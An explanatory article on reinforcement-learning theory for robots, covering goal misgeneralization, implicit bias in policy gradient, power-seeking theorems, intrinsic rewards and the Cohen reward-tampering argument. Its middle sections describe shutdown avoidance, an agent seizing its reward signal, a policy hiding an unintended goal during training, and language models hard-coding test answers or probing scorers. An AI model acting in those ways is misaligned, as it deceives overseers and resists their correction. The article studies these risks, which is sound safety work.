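A region with lower free energy $F_n$ has more probability. The first term, the number of attempts times the estimated regret at $w_0$, penalises bad scores. The second term, the LLC times the natural logarithm of the number of attempts, penalises complexity. The formula omits terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, including the effect of $\phi$.

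### When the better policy takes over

Compare a simple policy with a more complex one that has less regret. Let $\delta G$ be the extra regret of the simple policy and $\delta\lambda$ the extra LLC of the complex one. The simple policy's free energy minus the complex policy's is

$$n\,\delta G - \delta\lambda \log n$$

While this is negative, the simple policy has more probability. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the sign eventually changes, at the critical sample size $n^*$ where

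$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

(The equation has a second solution near $n = 1$, where a formula for large $n$ means nothing.)

As an invented example, let $\delta\lambda = 20$. If $\delta G = 0.05$, the ratio $\delta\lambda/\delta G$ is 400, and the two policies are equally probable at $n^*$, about 3,230 attempts. Halving the difference in regret to $\delta G = 0.025$ more than doubles $n^*$, to about 7,090. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. In the first case, the better policy is already more than 600 trillion times more probable by 4,000 attempts.

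The size of $\delta G$ depends on how often the two policies earn different returns. Suppose the simple policy runs to the corner, the complex one goes to the cheese, and the simple one earns 0.5 less on average in each distinguishing level. Then $\delta G$ is 0.05 if one level in ten is distinguishing, 0.025 if one in twenty is, and 0.0005 if one in a thousand is. In the last case, $n^*$ rises to about 527,000, assuming that $\delta\lambda$ stays at 20. If training contains no distinguishing levels, $\delta G$ is zero and training will not favour the complex policy, however much data it uses. Designers therefore have a reason to show an agent such levels more often than they naturally occur, as training for minimax expected regret tends to do.

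The timing of those levels could also matter. For learning without rewards, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* predicts that a training example's influence changes during training and peaks at the transitions between stages. If the same holds for learning with rewards, a distinguishing level would have the most effect around the time of the switch.

Elliott and colleagues point out a problem for safety arguments that assume training comes close enough to an optimal, safe policy. A worse policy can remain more probable whenever its LLC is lower by more than $\delta G \cdot n/\log n$. More computing power helps by raising $n$, but in any finite run some simpler, slightly wrong policy could still be more probable.

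### The mouse in an open room

To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues checked whether regret falls in sudden steps and the LLC rises at each of them. Their mouse moves on an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is at a random place in a share $\alpha$ of the levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. They train a convolutional policy network with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more probable in proportion to the return that followed them. There are only 14,520 possible states, so they can calculate the regret exactly and need to estimate only the LLC.

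Elliott and colleagues number the training stages described in the first section. In phase 1, the mouse drifts randomly up and left. In phase 2b, it goes to the corner, passing through the cheese on the way where possible. In phase 3, it goes directly to the cheese. They also define phase 2a, in which the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese. Not every training run includes every phase.

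The researchers measured the LLC in 25 runs with different random seeds, all with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$. The mean LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of about 6, 47 and 85. The LLC rose quickly when regret dropped, as the theory predicts.

The estimates come from a sampling procedure that repeatedly nudges the trained weights at random, keeps them near their starting point and records the regret. The average rise in regret, multiplied by 1,000 in this setup, is the estimated LLC. An LLC of 329 corresponds to an average rise of about 0.33. That is a large rise in an environment where regret cannot exceed 1, so the order of the phases is more trustworthy than the values. One estimate uses 144 million levels (five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels per step), which is feasible only in a fast simulator.

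The formula also offers a rough explanation of why some runs skip the corner-seeking phase. Phase 2b can have the lowest free energy only if the switch from phase 1 to 2b happens at a smaller $n$ than the switch from 2b to 3. With the mean estimates, this requires the second switch to save less than about 2.1 times as much regret as the first. A discount closer to one shrinks the saving from the first switch, because a phase 1 mouse also reaches the corner and only wastes steps against the walls. Placing the cheese randomly more often increases the saving from the second switch. Runs with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7 did go directly from phase 1 to phase 3.

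The timing of the first switch fits less well. Elliott and colleagues found that the number of updates before the switch from phase 1 to 2b closely follows

$$-180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.97 to 0.98 delays the switch by about 250 updates, as expected if waiting reduces the return less. Raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 also delays it, by about 70 updates, although Elliott and colleagues argue that a higher $\alpha$ strengthens the incentive to leave phase 1. This mismatch is a reason not to use the equation for $n^*$ to schedule real training.

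Late in phase 3 the LLC fell again in every run, while the behaviour and the regret barely changed. Gradient descent had apparently moved to a simpler arrangement of weights for the same policy. The LLC is a property of the weights, so two robots that behave identically can have different LLCs. A jump in the LLC suggests that something has changed inside the network, but further investigation is needed to determine whether the learned goal changed too.

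### Gaps between the theory and a robot

The link between the posterior and gradient descent is unproved. The posterior compares all regions of weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows one path and can get stuck. Elliott and colleagues match $n$ to the number of attempts training has used so far, which is a plausible convention for making predictions. The choice of reward scale is also unresolved. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies $\delta G$ by ten and moves $n^*$, even though the best policy stays the same.

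The proof also assumes that $g(\tau)$ is non-negative for every attempt that can occur, so no attempt can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy. It fails when chance affects the return. If even the best policy drops the cup in 10 per cent of attempts, the best expected return is 0.9, ignoring the discount, but a successful attempt earns 1, so its $g(\tau)$ is −0.1. Edmund Lau found an error in the original wording of this assumption, according to the November 2026 version of the paper.

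The free energy formula follows from the assumption above at a policy with the lowest possible regret. A corner-seeking policy, the kind that matters for goal misgeneralization, is at best a local minimum with higher regret. There the formula also needs a condition on the variance of the estimates, which must be checked case by case. The experiment supports the theory qualitatively, but it covers only one small gridworld with no obstacles, noise or moving body.

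Baker's funding proposal on Manifund describes similar stages in a richer environment, the survival game Craftax. The game rewards the first plant an agent puts down but not later ones. After the agents discovered this reward, they put down plants in many places in later episodes, then gradually cut back to a single plant. Baker saw a general pattern in which the range of situations that trigger a behaviour expands suddenly after the first reward, then shrinks as the agent learns what led to the reward.

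"Always plant" is plausibly simpler than "plant unless you have already planted", which requires some memory, so the observation fits singular learning theory. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, in which the first successful update makes planting more probable in all states that the network represents similarly, and later updates correct the excess. Measuring the LLC during such a run could help distinguish the two explanations. Baker presents the finding as preliminary and gives no counts. His earlier attempt to study a maze agent revealed little, because reward rose in one sudden jump with only subtle changes in the underlying algorithm.

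### Starting states that training never used

The free energy formula can't predict which of two policies training will favor when they have the same regret and the same LLC. Linear control provides a clear example. Convergence proofs for the linear-quadratic regulator normally assume a penalty on motor commands and starting states that cover every direction, which together leave a single best controller. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) drops both conditions, so infinitely many controllers reach the lowest training cost.

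In their setting the state is a vector $x$, the controller issues the command $u = Kx$, and the next state is $Ax + Bu$. The cost adds up the squared distance from the target over $H$ steps. A controller is optimal in training exactly when

$$(A + BK)\,x_0 = 0$$

for every starting state $x_0$ used in training, meaning that it reaches the target in one step. The condition leaves $K$ free in any direction that the starting states don't cover.

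In a simple example, a robot can lean forwards and sideways, its controller starts at zero, and every training attempt begins in a forward lean. If each lean stays as it is until a motor corrects it, the robot never leans sideways in training, so the controller's response to a sideways lean stays at exactly zero, however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for any direction that lies entirely outside what the training attempts visit.

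Now suppose that an uncorrected forward lean becomes a sideways lean at the next step, and vice versa. The untrained robot therefore leans both ways during its first attempt. With $H = 10$ and the learning rate from Razin and colleagues' theorem, a single update produces a controller that cancels a forward lean completely and removes five sixths of a sideways one. The robot then corrects its forward lean in one step and never tips sideways, so the gradient is zero and further training doesn't remove the remaining sixth. Longer attempts leave a smaller error, about 2 per cent for $H = 100$.

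The free energy formula cannot predict which optimal controller training will produce in this case. If we treat the excess training cost as regret, it grows near every optimal controller with the squares of the forward and sideways errors that remain after one step. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is therefore 1 for all of them, including the controller that ignores sideways leans. The outcome depends on which states the robot passed through during training while it was still incompetent.

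The size of the weights, a more familiar measure of simplicity, also fails to predict which controller policy gradient learns. When gradient descent fits a linear formula to labelled data, it converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the leaning example, the controller with the smallest weights does nothing about sideways leans, and policy gradient does not learn that controller when forward leans turn into sideways ones. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity.

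For systems with a randomly drawn matrix $A$, they prove that a single update improves the response to unseen directions on average. The guaranteed improvement is tiny, about 1.5 parts in 100 billion with five dimensions and five steps, because the theorem requires an extremely small learning rate. In experiments of the same size, random systems improved substantially, so the actual effect seems to be much larger than the guarantee.

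Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to steer a simulated pendulum and quadcopter. Both fall at first because an untrained network's commands are close to zero. The trained controllers handled unseen starting points below the trained ones almost perfectly. Doing well from the trained starting points did not guarantee this, since by changing the training objective the researchers also built controllers that did well from those points and badly from the others. For the quadcopter, success varied with the distance from the trained starting points.

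Starting with a poor controller therefore has some value. If the leaning robot began with a controller that already corrected forward leans, its gradient would be zero from the first update and it would learn nothing about sideways leans. Engineers often start with a competent controller to protect the machine. A real robot would still get some experience of other states from noise and random exploration, which the example leaves out. The theory also assumes exact gradients from a known model of the system, while most robot training estimates gradients from samples.

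Later work on linear-quadratic control has focused on what neural networks add. In *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026) analysed a one-dimensional system whose network reduces to two numbers, one for its response to positive states and one for its response to negative states. They proved that a sufficiently wide network, trained with small enough updates from a controller that already works, very probably stays stable throughout training and converges to the optimum. The theorem requires starting states on both sides of the target. If a robot always started on one side and never overshot, the response for the other side would get no gradient, the same gap that Razin and colleagues describe.

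Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe also show that networks giving the same response can learn at different speeds, depending on their weights. A single neuron contributes the product $vw$ of its two weights, but for small updates its learning speed is proportional to $v^2 + w^2$. Weights of 10 and 0.1 therefore give the same response as weights of 1 and 1 but learn about 50 times faster. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) reports that, in a certain sense, controllers built from several linear layers converge faster than a single matrix. Two robots that behave identically can therefore respond differently to further training.

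### When training starts from a working policy

When a robot learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement, the policy it learned by imitation can determine which of several equally good policies it ends up with. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient training converges to the optimal policy $\pi$ with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ among the optimal policies the network can represent, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training stays this close to the starting policy because each update only reweights behaviour that the policy already produces.

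Suppose that after imitation a robot arm carries the cup around the left of the laptop in 60 per cent of attempts, around the right in 30 per cent, and drops it in the remaining 10. Both routes earn the same reward. The closest optimal policy never drops the cup and goes left two thirds of the time and right one third, which keeps the two-to-one preference from the demonstrations. If $\pi_0$ picks every action with equal probability, the same rule selects the most random of the optimal policies. This agrees with the finding, which Razin and colleagues attribute to Hu and colleagues (2022), that softmax policies tend towards high randomness.

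If the cup's destination was always in the same corner of the table during the demonstrations, imitation could produce a robot that heads for that corner. Fine-tuning in scenes where the destination is still in that corner would not penalize this behaviour. The theorem compares only optimal policies, so it does not establish how long the behaviour would last once it reduced the reward.

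## Whether fully trained agents would pursue reward or power

The biases that determine which policy training produces are hard to predict for a real robot. Some theorists try to avoid relying on such predictions. They argue that some actions, such as staying switched on, help with many different goals, so a capable agent may take them whatever its goal is. A separate argument is that sufficiently advanced agents would pursue the reward signal itself, even at the expense of the task.

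### A fork with three end states

Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a dock where it shuts down for good, and the right branch leads to a room where it can settle at either a workbench or a window. The robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the place where it ends up matters. If we draw the rewards of the three places independently from the same continuous distribution, each place is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

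Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed this idea into a theorem. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions $R$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best possible expected return from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the reward of its current state, and the factor in front keeps the result bounded as $\gamma$ approaches one.

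If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the dock has a power of 1/2 and the doorway of the room has a power of 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. The share of reward functions that favour going right is also 2/3, but it is a different quantity. If each reward is instead the square of a uniform draw, the two powers become 1/3 and 1/2, but the share stays at 2/3.

The theorem doesn't need independent rewards, because it counts the ways of reassigning any reward function's values among the places. For example, rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the dock, workbench and window in six ways, and going right is best in four of them. Turner and colleagues prove that when one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, and the branches don't overlap, the larger branch is best under at least as many reassignments as the smaller one. Since a shut-down robot can't reach anywhere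 else, they conclude that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown in many environments.

"Most reward functions" here means most reassignments of rewards to states, each counted equally, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. An engineer could make shutdown optimal by setting the reward to 1 in the dock and 0 elsewhere. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they suspect that rewards without bad power-seeking incentives may be hard to find. "Power" here means having options, and they say it isn't yet formally understood when an agent that seeks it would take power away from others.

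The theorem also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a fully observable environment with finitely many states. No convergence theorem guarantees an optimal policy for the neural networks that control robots. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), partly relaxes the optimality assumption by extending the result to policies whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. In the fork example with uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.99$, the doorway keeps its advantage in power as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 16.5, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

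### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. They treat decision-making as a procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is $n$-retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if it meets two conditions. Every setting that leads to the first set must have $n$ different reshuffles that lead to the second, and no two of these reshuffles can ever produce the same setting. They prove that settings leading to the second set then outnumber those leading to the first by at least $n$ to one.

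In the fork example, whenever the dock has the highest reward, we can swap that reward with the workbench's or the window's. This gives $n = 2$ and explains the count of four against two. The 2019 theorem guaranteed only that going right wins at least half the time.

A simple learner that tries each action, records the rewards and then repeats the best one is retargetable, unlike a procedure that always goes to the dock whatever its settings. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early algorithm that combined Q-learning with a neural network, never learns to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so switching between those rewards doesn't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can find a sword there, as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more,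 swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will be more retargetable and therefore produce more power-seeking agents. Many robot controllers are still closer to DQN in how retargetable they are. If a walking controller observes only joint angles and a target speed, no choice of reward can teach it to protect an off switch it can't sense.

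The result also depends on whether the rewards apply to outcomes or to actions. Suppose only one of the game's five actions keeps the player alive. Most reshuffles of rewards over outcomes then favour survival, but four fifths of reshuffles over the first action favour one that kills the player. Turner and Tadepalli draw this distinction, and consider agents that can be retargeted over actions less worrying but also less useful. Robot rewards often combine the two, for example by scoring both the cup's final position and how smoothly the arm moves.

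### Goals that fit the training data

Neither theorem takes into account that training rules out some goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) do so in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the trained agent's actions in training were optimal. In CoinRun, the set contains both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". They assume training picks one goal from this set uniformly at random, then place the agent in an unfamiliar state where it can choose to shut down.

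The proof again swaps rewards. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the learned goal's reward for being shut down, which the agent receives once, and let $r$ be its reward for a place that the agent can revisit forever. $V$ is the number of visits it can make there, with later visits discounted. If shutdown is optimal, then

$$r_{\text{off}} \ge V r$$

Swapping the two rewards makes staying on worth $V r_{\text{off}}$ and shutting down worth only $r$, so the agent stays on whenever $V$ is greater than one. Neither state appeared in training, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one. If there are $n$ such places, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent for nine places. When $\gamma = 0.99$, a place counts if the robot can reach it within 459 steps and stay there.

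The weakest assumption is that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly from the training-compatible set. That set contains every possible assignment of rewards to unfamiliar states, including goals that reward cheese in every maze seen so far and a random patch of floor in the next one. A network that has learned to recognise cheese will probably recognise it in new mazes too, so training is unlikely to produce most of the goals in the set.

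The theorem also requires that no state from training is reachable from the new one, which is false for a warehouse robot that can drive back to a familiar aisle. Rewards must be non-negative too. If a robot's learned goal only penalises motor effort, its best option is to switch itself off at once. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions, along with finite states and actions, a high discount factor and the agent learning a goal at all, and ask for work on relaxing them.

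Even if power is useful for most goals, that may predict little about what a robot does next. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim but argues that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power. A robot choosing between two similar aisles is one example. According to the paper, the claim probably predicts more about agents that have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power, but no current robot has that chance.

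*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes a way training could lead to power-seeking that doesn't depend on counting goals. Suppose a highly capable policy has a wide-ranging goal that its designers did not intend, and expects to be penalised for revealing it. The policy therefore behaves well during training and earns high reward, which reinforces the unintended goal behind that behaviour. When it notices that training has ended, it may seek power more directly. This argument requires a policy that knows it is in training and plans beyond it, and the corner-seeking mouse does neither.

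### The argument for reward tampering

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would try to control its own reward signal. Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

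Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Reward may depend on the number the box displays, or on the number that reaches the computer. The agent can test which is right by holding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera. It will then receive a reward of 1, whatever the box displays. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second explanation, because the agent receives rewards only as the number that reaches the computer.

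Even an agent that finds this explanation unlikely may have reason to test it. Suppose the box displays 0.3, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the agent gives the signal explanation a 1 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, leaving the card in place adds 0.7 to every future reward, for a discounted total of 70, or 0.7 after weighting by the 1 per cent. If it is wrong, the agent loses at most 0.3 by covering the camera for one step.

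The full argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at coming up with hypotheses about its environment, so it thinks of both explanations.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the explanation in terms of the signal.
4. Testing the two explanations costs little, whichever of them is true.
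5. An agent with enough different actions available can probably find some way to take control of the signal.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption about available actions fails for a system that can only do a few things. This applies to a robot arm bolted to a table with no access to the computer that scores it, but less clearly to a mobile robot with hands and an internet connection.

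Once an agent controls its reward, it has a reason to keep anyone from taking that control away. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, they write that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

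Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and their concerns about each. One is imitation learning, which already produces much of the behaviour of today's robot arms. Another is to build agents that optimise only for the near future. An agent that optimises only for its next reward has little incentive to secure its reward signal for years to come.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

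Cohen's agent chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. Alexander Turner, lead author on the power-seeking theorems, disputes that training usually produces such agents. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli summarise his position that reward changes the network and how it generalises, but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. They add that reward functions are only a loose way of describing a trained agent's goals.

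The policy-gradient formula supports this view, because the expected update towards an action shrinks as the action becomes rarer. If the cup-carrying arm never touches the computer that records its score, no update can make touching it more likely. The updates strengthen whatever behaviour led to the delivery, which may have been a response to the cup, the mark or the corner of the table. A theorem that guarantees convergence to the best policy would rule out the possibility that the arm never touches the computer, but only because the theorem assumes that the agent eventually tries everything.

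Training selects for wanting anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for wanting reward itself. This weakens the common argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. If a mouse is rewarded only when it reaches the cheese, and the cheese is the only yellow object in the maze, training favours wanting reward, wanting cheese and wanting yellow things equally.

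Turner's argument is weaker for some systems than for others. Even a simple training algorithm could produce a network that plans ahead to get reward. Web text also contains descriptions of rewards, so a model trained on it may already take reward into account when it chooses an action, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that tendency. A small walking controller trained from scratch starts without any such information about rewards.

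A trained agent might pursue something other than reward or the intended task. Suppose engineers tell the cup-carrying robot never to tilt the cup by more than 20 degrees, to prevent spills. The robot might follow the written rule, the intention behind it, or a distorted version, such as keeping its wrist sensor's reading below 20. It might also pursue a proxy, such as the corner of the table, or come to value something generally useful, such as a full battery, for its own sake. A mixture of these goals is also possible, as in Langosco's maze network.

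Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model narrows the candidate motivations to those that would lead to behaviour that training selects. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, calls the model quite predictive in the short to medium term but concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. This omission matters little for a walking controller but more for a robot whose planner is a language model.

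### What reward hacking can tell us

Language models provide most of the recent evidence. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed software tests by writing the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys such behaviour and its links to broader misalignment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked.

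These cases are evidence against the idea that a high score means a model has learned the intended task. Whether they are also evidence against Turner's view depends on what "reward hacking" means. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he distinguishes specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Writing the expected answers into code is specification gaming, and a model could do it to pass the tests, please the user or finish quickly.

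One reader replied that the distinction may not be very natural, and another suggested asking where in the chain of causes the model intervenes. For the cup-carrying robot, the chain runs from the cup's position to the camera image, the program that scores the image, the recorded score and the update to the network. Hiding a spill from the camera intervenes early in the chain, and overwriting the score intervenes late. Even overwriting the score wouldn't reveal the robot's motive, because a robot that cares only about delivering cups might do it to prevent an update that would change its goal.

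Anthropic came closer to testing tampering directly by training a Claude model on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks that ended with a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote it in only a tiny share of trials. This is evidence that such training does not reliably produce agents that seize their reward, but the model came from an earlier generation, and an agent capable of the planning Cohen and colleagues describe might behave differently.

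Robot cases are scarcer and easier to explain without a desire for reward. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, using rewards based on people's judgements of video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This resembles Cohen's card in front of the camera, but the behaviour could arise without any knowledge of cameras or rewards, because people rated the clips highly and training made those movements more frequent.

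## What curiosity rewards make a robot do in the long run

A robot cannot learn from a reward it never receives. Suppose delivering the cup takes 20 correct commands in a row, and an untrained robot picks each one at random from three. It succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Failed attempts earn no reward, so the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Engineers often add an intrinsic reward, which the robot computes for itself and receives, for example, for seeing something surprising or learning something new.

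Engineers usually add an intrinsic reward only to help the robot find the task reward, but the training algorithm maximises the sum of the two. The robot's long-run behaviour therefore depends on which actions still produce intrinsic reward once it has learned all it can.

### Surprise and novelty

One common choice is to pay for prediction error. The robot has a model that predicts its next observation $\hat{s}'$, and the reward is the squared distance between this prediction and the observation $s'$ that arrives:

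$$r_{\text{error}} = \lVert \hat{s}' - s' \rVert^2$$

Early in training the model predicts almost everything badly, so nearly any new movement is rewarded. Later the robot gets less reward in the familiar parts of the room. But the average prediction error is the sum of the model's mistakes and the randomness of the world, and training removes only the mistakes. In the long run, the robot therefore gets the most reward for being near whatever is most random.

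Random network distillation replaces the next observation with a target that contains no randomness. Engineers take a network $f$ with random weights, never train it, and train a second network $\hat{f}$ to copy its output:

$$r_{\text{RND}} = \lVert \hat{f}(s') - f(s') \rVert^2$$

The outputs of $f$ are arbitrary, but the same observation always gives the same output, so the second network can learn to predict them. The tutorial chapter *Intrinsic Rewards* explains that the prediction error becomes small for states the agent visits often. The method became known through Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which DQN never left the first room. According to the 2018 announcement, quoted in Willison's *Reinforcement Learning with Prediction-Based Rewards*, the method exceeded average human performance on the game for the first time and periodically found all 24 rooms of the first level. Once the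 robot has seen everything many times, the bonus is close to zero everywhere, if the second network is large enough and doesn't forget.

Visit counts measure novelty more directly. If the robot has been in state $s$ a total of $N(s)$ times, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{count}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The first visit pays $\beta$ and the hundredth pays a tenth of that. A camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice, so engineers have to count groups of similar observations instead.

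This bonus also tends to zero, but a robot with no other reward keeps moving towards the places it has visited least, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Whether a reward vanishes matters only when the robot also has another reward.

### Paying for learning

Learning progress pays for a fall in prediction error instead of for the error itself. If $e_{\text{old}}$ is the average error over an earlier stretch of experience and $e_{\text{new}}$ the average over a recent one, then

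$$r_{\text{progress}} = e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}}$$

Early in training, a reward for learning progress is highest for the activity the robot can currently learn fastest. The robot gets no reward for activities it has mastered or those in which it makes no progress. Once it has learned all it can, the reward averages zero.

Information gain measures learning by the change in the robot's beliefs. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, describe the unknown physics and rewards of the environment by a function $f^*$. The gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$, given the data $\mathcal{D}$ so far, is

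$$I = H(\tilde{s}' \mid s, a, \mathcal{D}) - H(\tilde{s}' \mid s, a, f^*, \mathcal{D})$$

Here $\tilde{s}'$ is the next state together with the reward, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain the robot is about what will happen. The second is how uncertain it would still be if it knew exactly how the environment works. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing how the environment works.

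Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so Sukhija and colleagues use an upper bound:

$$I_u = \sum_j \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_{n,j}^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the quantities that the model predicts. $\sigma_{n,j}^2$ measures how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ for quantity $j$ after $n$ observations, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise that no model could predict. Early on, most of the predictions differ. As they converge, the bound goes to zero, even where the noise is large.

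### The noisy screen

Suppose a screen in the room turns black or white at random, with equal probability at each step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, halfway between black (0) and white (1), and it is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, watching the screen has a discounted value of 25, and a robot rewarded for prediction error will keep watching unless it finds something even less predictable. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

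A robot paid for information gain soon has reason to leave. It doesn't know at first that black and white are equally likely, so it estimates the screen's bias from what it has seen. After $n$ looks, the variance of that estimate is about $0.25/n$. The information in one more look is roughly this variance divided by twice the variance of the screen itself:

$$\frac{0.25/n}{2 \times 0.25} = \frac{1}{2n}$$

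The table shows the average reward for one more look at the screen. The units differ, so only the change from left to right is meaningful.

| Reward | After 100 looks | After 10,000 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.2525 | 0.2500 |
| Visit count, with $\beta = 1$ | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Learning progress | 0.000025 | 0.0000000025 |
| Information gain | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

Between look 100 and look 10,000, the robot rewarded for error collects about 2,475 units of reward, while the one rewarded for information collects about 2.3.

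Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, use a related reward that is easy to compute. They train several models to predict the next state, which a network has compressed into $J$ numbers, and pay for the variance among the predictions:

$$r_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathrm{Var}(\hat{z}_j)$$

After enough training on the screen, the models all predict 0.5. They are wrong at every step, but the reward is zero because their predictions are identical.

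Noise is harder to handle when it can produce more distinct images. A screen of 10 by 10 random black and white pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible images, so practically every image is new and a simple count-based bonus stays at its maximum. Random network distillation can fail in the same way until its second network has learned to copy $f$ on random pixel images in general.

Learning progress can fail too, because the robot has to estimate it from noisy errors. Suppose a different screen is white 80 per cent of the time and the robot already predicts white with probability 0.8. Its squared error is 0.04 when the screen is white and 0.64 when it is black. If the robot compares its average error over successive batches of 100 looks, and the engineers count negative progress as zero, chance alone will keep producing an average reward of about 0.014 per comparison indefinitely.

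### Options and skills

Empowerment pays for control over the future. It is the largest amount of information that the robot's next actions can carry about the state in which it ends up:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s' \mid s)$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions, $s'$ is the state after it, and the maximum is over ways of choosing $a$. If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the robot can reach. The noisy screen adds nothing, because the robot's actions don't affect it. A remote control that selects one of eight still pictures could add up to $\ln 8$, or about 2.08.

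Early in training, the robot estimates empowerment with a poor model of what its actions do. The estimate improves as the robot learns, but the reward doesn't fade. At the fork in the corridor from the previous section, the dock has an empowerment of $\ln 1 = 0$, because a shut-down robot stays in one state whatever it does. The doorway, which leads to two places, has an empowerment of at least $\ln 2$. The power-seeking theorems concern robots that keep their options open as a means to some other goal. A robot trained on empowerment is rewarded for the options themselves, so it has a reason not to lose them by settling at the workbench.

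An agent trained this way may still form goals that look more ordinary. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) argues that goals emerge even without drives such as thirst. For example, an agent may move with guided randomness because this increases its empowerment or the range of states it occupies.

Skill discovery pays for being recognisable. In a well-known version by Eysenbach and colleagues from 2018, the robot receives a random label $z$ at the start of each attempt, and a separate network $q$ tries to guess the label from the states that the robot visits. The reward is

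$$r_{\text{skill}} = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

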